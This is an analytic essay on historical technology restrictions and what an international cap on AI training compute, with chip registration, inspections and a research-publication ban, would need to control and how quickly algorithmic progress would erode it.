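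| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | US funding for work that might make three kinds of virus more dangerous | Foreign and privately funded laboratories remained free to do it | Delay to about twenty projects, around half of which won exemptions | The government resumed funding, with case-by-case review |
| Human cloning, since 1997 | Creating a child by cloning | No verified case | Few clear benefits so far | Many national bans remain |
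| Heritable gene editing, chiefly since 2015 | Pregnancies from edited embryos | He Jiankui, in 2018 | Possibly some prevention of inherited disease | Most restrictions remain; a court jailed He |
| Strep A vaccines, 1979–2005 | Vaccines made from group A streptococcus, in the United States | Researchers ran at least one small trial before the rule ended | Possibly many years of vaccine development | The regulator withdrew its rule as obsolete |
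| Biological weapons, since 1972 | Development, production and stockpiling | The Soviet Union, on a huge scale | Little of civilian value | Russia admitted the breach in 1992; the treaty remains |
| Encryption exports, 1990s | Strong encryption leaving the United States | Programmers, foreign companies and anyone with a copy | Lost sales and weaker security | The government dropped most controls in 2000 |
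| Nuclear weapons, since 1968 | Spread to more countries | India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty; North Korea left | Inspections and limits on civilian technology | Nine states have the weapons; the treaty remains |

In July 1974 eleven American molecular biologists, led by Paul Berg, asked colleagues everywhere to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that can live in the human gut. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*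 notes that the guidelines still prohibited some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Berg's report that researchers did countless recombinant DNA experiments in the 33 years after Asilomar without a reported incident, and concludes that strict controls need not sacrifice progress. The safety record may not be due to the controls, since it would look the same if the experiments had never been dangerous. But progress did continue. Scientists had bacteria producing human insulin by 1978, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982.

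The gain-of-function research that caused alarm alters a virus to learn whether it could become more infectious or more deadly. In October 2014, after American government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in these ways. A funder can stop work easily by withholding grants, but it cannot stop researchers who do not want its money. It also has to decide which experiments a pause covers. In 2016 the National Institutes of Health judged that coronavirus experiments it was helping to fund in Wuhan fell outside the pause, and critics still dispute that judgment.

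The strep A case shows how much harm a restriction can do. Group A streptococcus causes sore throats and sometimes rheumatic fever, which damages the heart. In a vaccine trial in the 1960s, two or three of 21 vaccinated children developed rheumatic fever, the disease the vaccine was meant to prevent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted a rule against such vaccines in 1979 and withdrew it in 2005. Grace lists this as a ban on human trials that lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. "Ban" is slightly too strong, since researchers published a small American trial in 2004. To illustrate the possible harm with invented figures, if the rule delayed by ten years a vaccine that would have prevented a quarter of those deaths, it led to about 1.25 million deaths. The true delay may have been much shorter, because two decades after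 the FDA withdrew the rule there was still no licensed vaccine.

Human cloning is a useful test of whether technologies are inevitable because people predicted it in print. In 1997, Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. According to *the myth of technological inevitability*, Wired magazine spent the next five years arguing that human cloning was the future and that everyone should get used to it. Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in the magazine that fear of clones was a form of racism. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced a verified human clone. Grace finds restraint over human genetics notable because many countries adopted it without explicit coordination, even though she thinks some genetic techniques would have made them more competitive.

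He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, broke that restraint. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. His small team used CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool that other scientists had developed for different purposes. Bostrom describes this process, in which general progress makes a forbidden act easier until a small effort is enough. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and no rush of imitators followed. But by 2025 American start-ups were raising money to study embryo editing, so the restraint may not last.

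### How controls leaked

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of its sponsors, but soon after signing it built a vast secret weapons programme, partly inside an organisation that presented itself as a civilian maker of medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Boris Yeltsin's later admission that the convention had been violated. Joy had pointed to America's decision to give up biological weapons as a hopeful precedent. That decision may well have made the United States safer, but it did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop.

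American encryption controls failed for a different reason. The mathematics of strong encryption was already published, and programs could be copied at no cost. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, and for much of the 1990s it let companies export ordinary software only if the secret keys were short, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ possible values, few enough that a French student using a network of computers found one in eight days in 1995. A 128-bit key has about $3 \times 10^{26}$ times as many. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program free of charge in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. The export rules did not cover books, so his supporters later printed the program's source code as a book, and people overseas scanned it back into computers.

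These controls kept strong encryption out of much ordinary software for several years, so even this failed attempt at restriction caused some delay. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak keys that the old rules had required.

Nuclear weapons are harder to classify. Physicists first tried to control knowledge about them. In 1939 Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, urged colleagues to withhold their results from Germany, but a French group published anyway. Journals later adopted a better scheme, which Grace summarises. They checked papers and recorded who had made each discovery first, but held back the details, so that scientists could keep quiet without losing credit. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and warned Stalin that the United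 States was probably building a bomb.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers have learned from such failures that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had the more modest aim of keeping the weapons from spreading further. President Kennedy had said in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them during the 1970s, but only nine have them today. If the danger grows with the number of owners, limiting the weapons to nine countries over eight decades has achieved a good deal.

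### What went with success

Nobody can work out the separate effect of each condition from these eight cases, which are well known partly because their outcomes were striking. But the cases do suggest some conditions that matter.

A technology is much easier to control when inspectors can see it. A uranium enrichment plant is large and needs specialised equipment that few suppliers make, so governments can watch both the plant and the trade in that equipment. A laboratory making bacterial weapons can look like a vaccine factory, and inspectors can't see a copied program at all. This matters less when people who break a rule want credit for it. He Jiankui worked in secret but revealed the birth of the gene-edited twins himself because he expected admiration, while Soviet weapons scientists had no such reason to reveal their work.

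Restraint was also easier when a technology had little military value, as with human cloning. The governments that cheated most seriously did so over weapons, and Kurzweil's and More's warnings about unscrupulous rivals fit those cases best. But states have sometimes abandoned even technologies with strong military value. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies the governance of AI, writes in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so between 22 and 29 of those programmes left no lasting arsenal.

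Many of those governments had a substitute for a bomb of their own, because an alliance with the United States offered protection. Substitutes also made other restrictions easier to keep. Infertile couples who might have wanted a clone could use IVF or a donor, and the fathers He Jiankui recruited could have had their sperm washed, a routine procedure, to avoid passing on HIV. Software exporters, by contrast, had no substitute for working encryption to offer their customers.

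In biology, the most important factor was agreement among researchers, who could enforce it through journals, grants and reputations. Most programmers, by contrast, thought the encryption rules were foolish, and some evaded them for fun. Agreement can also break down quickly. Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by methods such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, was almost taboo among climate scientists for a long time. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, reports that papers on the topic increased more than twentyfold within two years after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo.

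AI Impacts argues that restricting the use of a technology can also slow its development. The cost of a new technology usually falls by a constant fraction each time total production doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, ten doublings reduce it to about a tenth of its starting level, but an industry that stops building misses those reductions. AI Impacts thinks something like this happened to nuclear power after about 1970. Public opposition and regulation reduced the number of new plants, so engineers learned less from building them, and the resulting high costs further discouraged construction.

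### Does anyone lift a pause?

Hanson doubts, based on history, that a committee with the power to stop AI would ever relent. He says that societies have blocked big changes and outside forces have later unblocked them, but he knows of no committee that had the power to hold off a change until it looked good, did so, and then allowed it.

Societies have stopped research before and later allowed it to resume. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier kinds of recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a panel of local citizens, none of them working in the field, who questioned scientists for several months and then recommended that the work proceed under extra safeguards. The council agreed in February 1977. A federal advisory committee on recombinant DNA later relaxed the national guidelines. It also reviewed each proposal to put new genes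 into patients, and approved the first gene therapy trial in 1990.

Britain offers an even closer match. Its law prohibited doctors from starting a pregnancy with an embryo whose DNA they had altered. Some women have faults in their mitochondria, small structures in the cell with their own DNA, and pass serious diseases to their children. Scientists proposed replacing the faulty mitochondria with a donor's. Between 2011 and 2016, the fertility regulator convened expert panels four times to review the technique's safety. Parliament voted to permit it in 2015, but the regulator waited for the last panel before it licensed a clinic in 2017. The US government also resumed gain-of-function funding in December 2017 after a long review by an advisory board. Ordinary drug approval follows the same pattern, since a regulator holds back every new medicine until it has seen enough evidence, and then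 allows many of them.

Hanson could fairly answer that he was talking about bigger changes than these. The bodies that lifted these restrictions governed one city, one country or one kind of treatment, and most of them included or consulted people who wanted the work to succeed. International bodies have a poorer record of lifting restrictions. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission agreed to halt commercial whaling and to reassess the decision by 1990. Its scientists devised a method for setting safe catches, but the commission never lifted the halt, and Japan eventually left so that it could resume commercial whaling. Whaling is not a new technology, but in this case a pause with a promised review became something very like a ban.

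Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the ozone layer and the climate, and found that none specifies criteria for ending the agreement itself. Most set out how a member can leave. The United States withdrew in 2002 from its treaty with Russia limiting missile defences because it wanted those defences, and Japan gave notice to end the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which had capped the size of warships. Hanson would call those outside forces. But the founders of a treaty against biological weapons had no reason to say when such weapons would become acceptable, so the lack of criteria for ending these agreements is weaker evidence about a pause that everyone intends to end.

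Hanson's worry is reasonable because, according to AI Impacts, regulators take the blame for approvals that go badly and get little credit for those that go well. The FDA took 26 years to withdraw its strep A rule. The restrictions that ended sooner had mostly been temporary from the start or had someone whose job was to reconsider them.

### Why counting cases misleads

Beyond these eight examples, Maas has described his survey as holding about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need investigation. Some are deliberate decisions about dangerous technology. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, treaties ended the American weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, and Edward Teller's plans for a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima were never carried out.

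According to the Verfassungsblog essay, investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up weaving, appeared only in 1733, although people had been using looms for five thousand years. Grace gives the similar example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial disease was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. These cases suggest that useful technologies do not always arrive as soon as they could. They are not evidence that restrictions work, because in most of them nobody was trying to stop the technology.

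Maas argues that even a long list of cases understates how often people hold back from developing a technology. People hear about the weapons that somebody built and the treaties that failed to prevent them, but rarely about weapons that nobody built. Some decisions left no public record. In other cases, people later assume that the technology could never have worked, when in fact somebody chose not to pursue it. The undercount is plausible, particularly for military projects, but its size is almost by definition unknowable.

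There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because people tend to abandon technologies that are expensive, unreliable or useless, and may afterwards give a more flattering reason. Nuclear-powered aircraft were obviously dangerous, but as Maas says, they were also very costly. A bomb far larger than any target has little military use. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a taste for petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but the batteries of the time gave electric cars a short range, which surely explains much of the decline. If a technology had little to offer, its absence is no evidence of whether people can resist one that offers a lot.

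AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* tries to screen out such cases by counting only those in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms to others. This is the right kind of test for AI, though few cases clearly pass it. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year for a cost of 1 to 10 billion, and that testing covid vaccines on deliberately infected volunteers might have brought them forward by more than a month. But nobody could have captured most of that value for themselves. A vaccine company that finished a month sooner would have saved many lives without necessarily selling many more doses. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

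Nobody knows how large either bias is, so we can't assume that they cancel out. Even a perfect list of successes would not give a success rate, because that also requires a count of the attempts. Still, if nine in ten of Maas's candidates turned out to involve technologies that were unattractive or merely neglected, the remaining 16 would be enough to refute the claim that restraint never happens.

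### How far AI resembles the successes

Like nuclear technology, AI depends, at least for now, on physical inputs that are hard to produce, which makes it easier to control. The chips for frontier training come from a small and complex industry, so plans such as the one in *The Closing Window* (2026) rely on tracking chips and monitoring the places that house them. But AI Impacts points out that an observer may struggle to tell whether a data centre is training an AI model or updating a search engine, whereas a nuclear power station under construction is easy to recognise.

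In most other ways, AI looks more like the technologies that people failed to restrict. It has obvious military uses. Its developers are already selling it and can capture much of its value, whereas developers of a technology that made the climate safer could not. Trained models and research results are information, so they leak, as encryption did. Existing models and narrower systems can partly substitute for more capable ones, but they will not satisfy a company that is behind its rivals. Many AI researchers acknowledge the danger, but they have reached nothing like the agreement that biologists reached at Asilomar, in a field that was then about two years old and had no products to sell.

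Maas reaches a similar judgment. When a single country gave up a technology, the path to any payoff was often long and uncertain, with nothing profitable along the way, and one institution usually controlled the work. Other abandoned technologies met strong public aversion. He finds these features absent or weaker in AI. Supporters of a halt do not claim a close precedent either, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concedes that history has no perfect analogy for its proposal.

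How effective a restriction has to be depends on the danger. AI Impacts notes that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with the amount of the technology, so two nuclear power stations are about twice as worrying as one. For such technologies, a rule that prevents most of the building prevents most of the harm. But if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a global catastrophe, a treaty that worked as well as the one on nuclear weapons might only delay it, because someone new would still acquire the technology every decade or two.

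## What would an AI restriction have to control, and how long could it hold?

How long a restriction could delay superintelligence depends on what developers need and whether they continue to need it. Nuclear material is easier to control in this respect, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen greatly since 1945. AI developers, by contrast, need less computing power every year to reach the same capability. A cap on compute that is strict when governments adopt it can therefore become loose within a few years, even if everyone complies.

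### What developers need

Building a frontier model requires chips, a data centre, algorithms and skilled people. A developer can skip much of the work by starting from published weights.

| Input | How visible it is | How concentrated it is | How easily a developer could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | New ones come from a few known factories; old ones could be anywhere | A handful of companies make the best ones | Only by building a new supply chain, perhaps over a decade |
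| Data centres | Obvious if large, hard to find if small | Most chips sit in relatively few sites | Fairly easily, for anyone who has the chips |
| Algorithms | Invisible until somebody publishes or uses them | Spread across companies and universities | Often, since different methods can do the same job |
| People | Known to employers and colleagues | Perhaps hundreds are critical; millions know the basics | Slowly, by training new ones |
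| Published weights | Public, but nobody can see the private copies | Not at all | No need, since copies do not wear out |

Chips are the easiest of these to control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. It reports that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them. Two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips use. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. *AI breakout time* points out that one of these $400 million machines is much easier to trace than a $40,000 chip, and that a country would need its own cutting-edge lasers and optics before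 it could build one. China is working on a domestic supply chain. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the essayist Scott Alexander says Chinese planners expect catching up with American chip production to take about ten years.

People who favour restrictions disagree about whether anyone could hide a data centre. *We need a hardware moratorium now* claims that data centres are easy to hide and chip factories are hard to hide. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could find large data centres. Both may be right, because the difficulty depends on the data centre's size. One H100, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of measurement, draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts without cooling, and satellites can see the power lines. MIRI considers clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find, and clusters of 10,000 probably easy too. It is unsure about clusters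 of 1,000, and thinks those of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

A developer might also spread one training run over many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that this would make undeclared clusters harder for inspectors to find, though whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose them. According to Alexander's later essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), the largest successful run of this kind so far reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and even that used specialised AI chips.

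Algorithms are much harder to control, because they are ideas and are easy to copy. *Why a research ban?*, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, traces the whole boom in language models to a single 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the type of network used in nearly all of today's language models.

A government could identify the leading AI researchers because there are so few of them. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have some basic technical knowledge. A government could interview the few hundred but not the millions, and MIRI accepts that a small team working on an entirely different approach to AI, with ordinary computers, might escape notice.

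Once model weights are published, no one can recall them. By MIRI's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025, and had released the weights of many of them. The draft treaty forbids anyone to retrain these released models with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP, but does not try to collect their weights. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes rules on training a model, on modifying it afterwards and on inference (running the finished model). If a dangerous model already exists, a rule on training it comes too late, and governments would have to control inference.

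### How a cap on compute would work

Nobody can reliably tell what a model will be able to do before training it, so a regulator cannot forbid only dangerous AI in advance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) instead uses the size of the training run as a proxy. Its scheme would first exempt every computer too small for a large run, so that owners of personal computers would not have to prove compliance, and then check that nobody uses the remaining machines for one.

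MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and requires permission for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Smaller runs don't have to be reported. The ban is strict even by 2025 standards, since the Chinese company DeepSeek already had a model trained with about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP by then. MIRI chose a low limit partly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and partly to leave a margin in case training methods improve.

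Inspectors would record new AI chips as factories make them, then track them through sale and transport until they are installed in declared buildings. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Existing chips are more of a problem because there are so many of them. Each country would have 120 days to find and register every cluster with more power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' locations and, where possible, serial numbers, and governments would update it at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so that its owner couldn't write it off and repair it later. Companies would still own their chips, but might have to move small clusters into larger buildings and use them remotely.

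MIRI chose the 16-chip limit based on how much computing that many chips can do in a reasonable time. At 8-bit precision and half their maximum speed, 16 H100s perform about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second, so they would take a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$. An unregistered cluster just below the limit could therefore do medium-sized runs, but would take a very long time to break the ban. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in 12 days. MIRI expects governments to register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, clusters of 1,000 within ten days and clusters of 100 within a hundred days, but thinks the smallest clusters would take about two years.

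A developer planning a run between the two thresholds would hand over its training code and an estimate of the compute, and give officials supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and could approve only methods from an agreed list. If the model showed worrying abilities during training, officials could order a pause.

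Inspectors would then have to check what the chips are doing. Training normally requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so linking them with slow cables would let a company run its existing models but not train new ones. Officials could also measure power use, install cameras and repeat a sample of the declared computations to check that the results match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests studying a building's design to make sure it has no hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. In time, chips might have built-in locks, but MIRI thinks robust ones are two to five years away, and inspectors would have to be on site until then.

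If one country suspected another of hiding a cluster, it could request a surprise inspection, with access within 24 hours. But MIRI's proposed treaty would require its executive council to approve the inspection unanimously. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each could still use satellites, spies and informants to watch the other, and a refusal would look suspicious, but this veto is a weak point in a treaty designed for countries that do not trust each other.

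Commercial secrecy could also be an obstacle. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. The paper recommends inspecting only the largest clusters, which is sensible as long as no smaller ones are dangerous.

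*The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) proposes changing the hardware instead of monitoring it. Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wants factories to stop making chips that can train models and to produce "inference-only" chips that can run only approved models, so that a stolen chip would be useless for training. He says that governments could also locate and govern more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. How much the remainder matters depends on how many chips there are. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, the missing 0.1 per cent would be 20,000 chips. Someone who gathered them all in one place could complete a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in about two months. Missing chips would more likely be scattered among many owners, which would make them much less dangerous.

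### How quickly a cap erodes

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes $C$ FLOP to produce today, that governments cap training at $K$ FLOP, and that better methods divide the compute required by $f$ every year. After $t$ years the capability requires $C/f^t$, so it fits under the cap after

$$t=\frac{\ln(C/K)}{\ln f}$$

years. If $C$ is $10^{26}$ and $K$ is $10^{24}$, the cap starts with a hundredfold margin. How long that lasts depends on $f$, and researchers disagree about $f$ by a wide margin.

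MIRI's paper uses a figure of 3-fold a year, from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites the same study as finding a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. It also cites an argument by Whitfill that the total may be about ten times too high, because the most efficient methods tended to appear in the largest runs. That would reduce the rate to about 2. Later estimates have mostly been higher. Ho and other colleagues compared models across many benchmarks in 2025 and got about 6. Late that year Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI treaty, got 16 and 60 from different comparisons of recent models.

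| Yearly improvement in methods | Source of the estimate | Years until a $10^{26}$ capability fits under a $10^{24}$ cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Ho and colleagues' 2024 total, with Whitfill's correction | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024, as used by MIRI | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | Ho and other colleagues, 2025 | 2.6 |
| 16-fold | Scher, lower figure | 1.7 |
| 60-fold | Scher, higher figure | 1.1 |

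The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study measured how well models predict text, while the later estimates use scores on tests of ability. Those scores also reflect better training data, some of it written by larger models, and more training after the first stage. This broader measure is more relevant to a regulator setting a cap, who cares about what a model can do and not which improvement made it possible.

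These rates all come from a world in which companies train enormous models and researchers share many of their results, so they would probably fall if both stopped. Small models improve quickly partly by learning from the output of large ones, and under a cap there would be no new large ones to learn from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also found that the benefit of switching from an older type of network to the transformer grew with the size of the training run. If other big advances are like that, a developer who can't exceed $10^{24}$ FLOP will get less out of them. The paper also found that several improvements together can yield less than the product of their separate effects.

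There are also reasons to think that progress would not slow much. Under a cap, the only legal way to build a better model would be to use compute more efficiently, so ambitious researchers who now work on scale would work on efficiency instead. Existing models could help them, since a cap on training would not stop anyone from using a finished model to search for better methods. MIRI judged in August 2025 that the models of the time were not obviously capable of this, but their successors may be. Progress is also uneven. According to an estimate that MIRI cites, the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress.

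Governments could respond by lowering the cap, and the draft treaty lets its chief official do so immediately for thirty days, pending approval. But they would then have to police smaller runs, which need fewer chips. With methods improving threefold a year, a cap that starts at $10^{24}$ would have to fall to $10^{22}$ after 4.2 years to exclude the same capabilities, and 16 chips can do a run of that size in a week.

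### Banning the publication of algorithms

This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well. If a ban cut the rate from a factor of 3 a year to 1.5, the hundredfold margin would last more than 11 years instead of 4. At the old rate, making the cap a hundred times stricter would add only 4.2 years.

The draft treaty would restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose models, ways of training them on scattered computers, and improvements in AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or designing drugs, could continue. MIRI suggests starting with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and be paid. As a precedent, it cites a 1946 American law under which information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone, including a private citizen, produces it. Courts have not settled whether that rule is constitutional.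 A magazine tested it in 1979 by preparing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped its case against the magazine.

*Why a research ban?* concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might form underground networks. It estimates that a ban on publishing would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all corporations, and leaves the rest to the police. The percentage is a guess, but the general point is sound, because research advances much faster when thousands of people can read each other's work and get paid for it. However, the encryption controls of the 1990s failed to contain a far smaller body of published knowledge among programmers who thought the rules were foolish. A ban on AI papers would work better only if most researchers believed in it.

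The ban's scope would also be hard to define. A new method for training a network to read X-rays may work just as well for a general-purpose model, and its inventor might not know that beforehand. Frontier companies already keep many of their best methods to themselves, so a rule against publishing would affect universities more than the companies closest to superintelligence. To slow those companies down, a government would have to forbid the research itself and send inspectors. The draft treaty therefore provides for interviews with former AI researchers, monitoring of where they work, and auditors inside some organisations.

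Some people who want a cap also want AI research to be published. Plan A, a 2026 proposal by the forecasting group the AI Futures Project for a deal between the United States and China, would require companies to publish the research behind their models. This is meant to stop any one company from getting far ahead, since every company with the same amount of compute could then build a comparable AI. Publication would spread power more widely, but it would also help anyone hiding an illegal cluster.

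### What happened when America withheld chips from China

The closest thing to a real test of these controls is the American restriction on selling AI chips to China. In October 2022 the US government barred exports of the most powerful AI chips, along with much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slower versions for the Chinese market, and the government restricted those a year later. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell its EUV machines to China. In January 2026 the United States relaxed its policy and set conditions for selling certain chips. Alexander lists some of these conditions, including checks on customers' identities and independent tests of each chip's performance.

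The controls kept a lot of computing power out of China, but some still got through. MIRI thinks smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country. It gives no source, and the range is so wide that it mostly shows how little outsiders know. Even 100,000 chips could complete a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in about 12 days if they were all in one place, although the smuggled chips presumably went to many buyers. Chinese companies have also been able to rent computing power in other countries.

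China's best models have stayed fairly close to America's. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, found in early 2026 that they had trailed by about seven months on average since 2023. MIRI estimated in late 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are now mostly Chinese, so they trail America's best models by a similar margin. In mid-2026 Alexander expected open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos, two of Anthropic's most capable models, within 6 to 12 months if trends continued.

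By the erosion formula, if methods improved threefold a year and everyone had access to them, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about two years behind. At a sixteenfold rate, it would be ten months behind. The seven-month gap therefore suggests that Chinese developers had more compute for their best models than one might suppose, or that methods improve and spread faster than the older estimates imply. In either case, a cap that relies on chips alone would be less effective than expected.

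The export controls may have had some effect, since nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow", accepting weaker models for about ten years while catching up on chips. A follower can learn from the leader's papers, products and mistakes. If the leader stopped and China carried on, China would have to do its own research beyond that point, and MIRI says it is unclear how long anyone would take to get from the present frontier to superintelligence. The controls also had to keep chips out of one country while Nvidia sold them freely to many others. A worldwide register would be easier to enforce in this respect, because an unregistered cluster would be illegal anywhere.

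### The price in liberty

Dan Hendrycks proposed an indefinite pause on only the largest training runs, and Max Hodak warned in reply that a training ban would mean a surveillance state. Constantin reports that Hendrycks would let companies keep selling access to their existing models. A pause like that seems unlikely to require surveillance of ordinary people, at least at first.

Alexander makes this reply at length in defence of Plan A, under which chip factories, their customers and data centres would all register with the government and submit to inspections. He compares this to the way the United States regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax, where factories and pharmacies face similar rules and most people who do not make or sell the drug hardly notice. He guesses that the plan would move chip-making from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for strictness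 of regulation and raise prices by a few per cent, though a chip expert he consulted thought the change would be larger. The comparison is still a good one, since there are far fewer advanced chip factories than pharmacies.

*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from the same website as *Why a research ban?*, makes a similar case for a complete ban. It argues that treaties against chemical and nuclear weapons did not produce totalitarianism, and that a ban on AI research today would not have to be particularly invasive because frontier AI requires so many specialised chips and so much electricity. But it adds that if people keep improving chips and algorithms, a consumer laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development in ten years.

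With methods improving threefold a year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only about 100 chips 4.2 years from now. Intelligence agencies can probably find a cluster of the first size but may well miss one of the second. The exemption for small clusters would shrink too. To keep the same capabilities out of reach, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to a single chip after two and a half years, or after one year at the sixteenfold rate. Inspectors who started with a few hundred large buildings would by then have to cover universities, small companies and some private homes.

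Alexander's reassurance about phones and laptops has the same weakness. He cites Plan A's estimate that someone would need to link 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, which nobody could do secretly. Plan A would consider limits on consumer hardware if production seemed likely to reach twice its present level, which Alexander doesn't expect until the mid-2030s. But doubling efficiency helps a rule-breaker as much as doubling hardware, and at a threefold yearly rate it takes less than eight months. After four years, training the same model would take 0.06 per cent of the world's devices instead of 5 per cent. Linking millions of phones would still be very awkward. Under Plan A, the permitted level of AI would also rise over time, so a model equal to today's best would be less of a threat, but under a permanent ban such a model would still matter.

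So Hodak and Alexander can both be right, but about different years. A cap adopted while a dangerous training run needs tens of thousands of chips is ordinary industrial regulation. If governments keep the cap but let methods improve, they will eventually have to choose between monitoring ordinary computers and abandoning the cap. Restricting research can delay that choice, but it requires monitoring researchers, which many people would find at least as objectionable as inspecting data centres.

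Other critics worry more about who would do the monitoring than about the monitoring itself. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded fast.ai, an organisation that teaches people to build AI models, argued in 2023 that licensing powerful models would concentrate power, because only a few companies and officials would have full access to them. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny, which it counts as an existential risk in its own right.

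Howard's objection is strongest against a licence, which still allows somebody to build the dangerous thing, and weaker against a ban that also binds governments, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. MIRI adds that the present course concentrates power even more, since perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, assuming that anyone could control it. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, or impossible, the treaty would create powerful institutions to prevent something that was not about to happen. The draft treaty also gives the United States and China a great deal of authority over everyone else's research, with a veto each.

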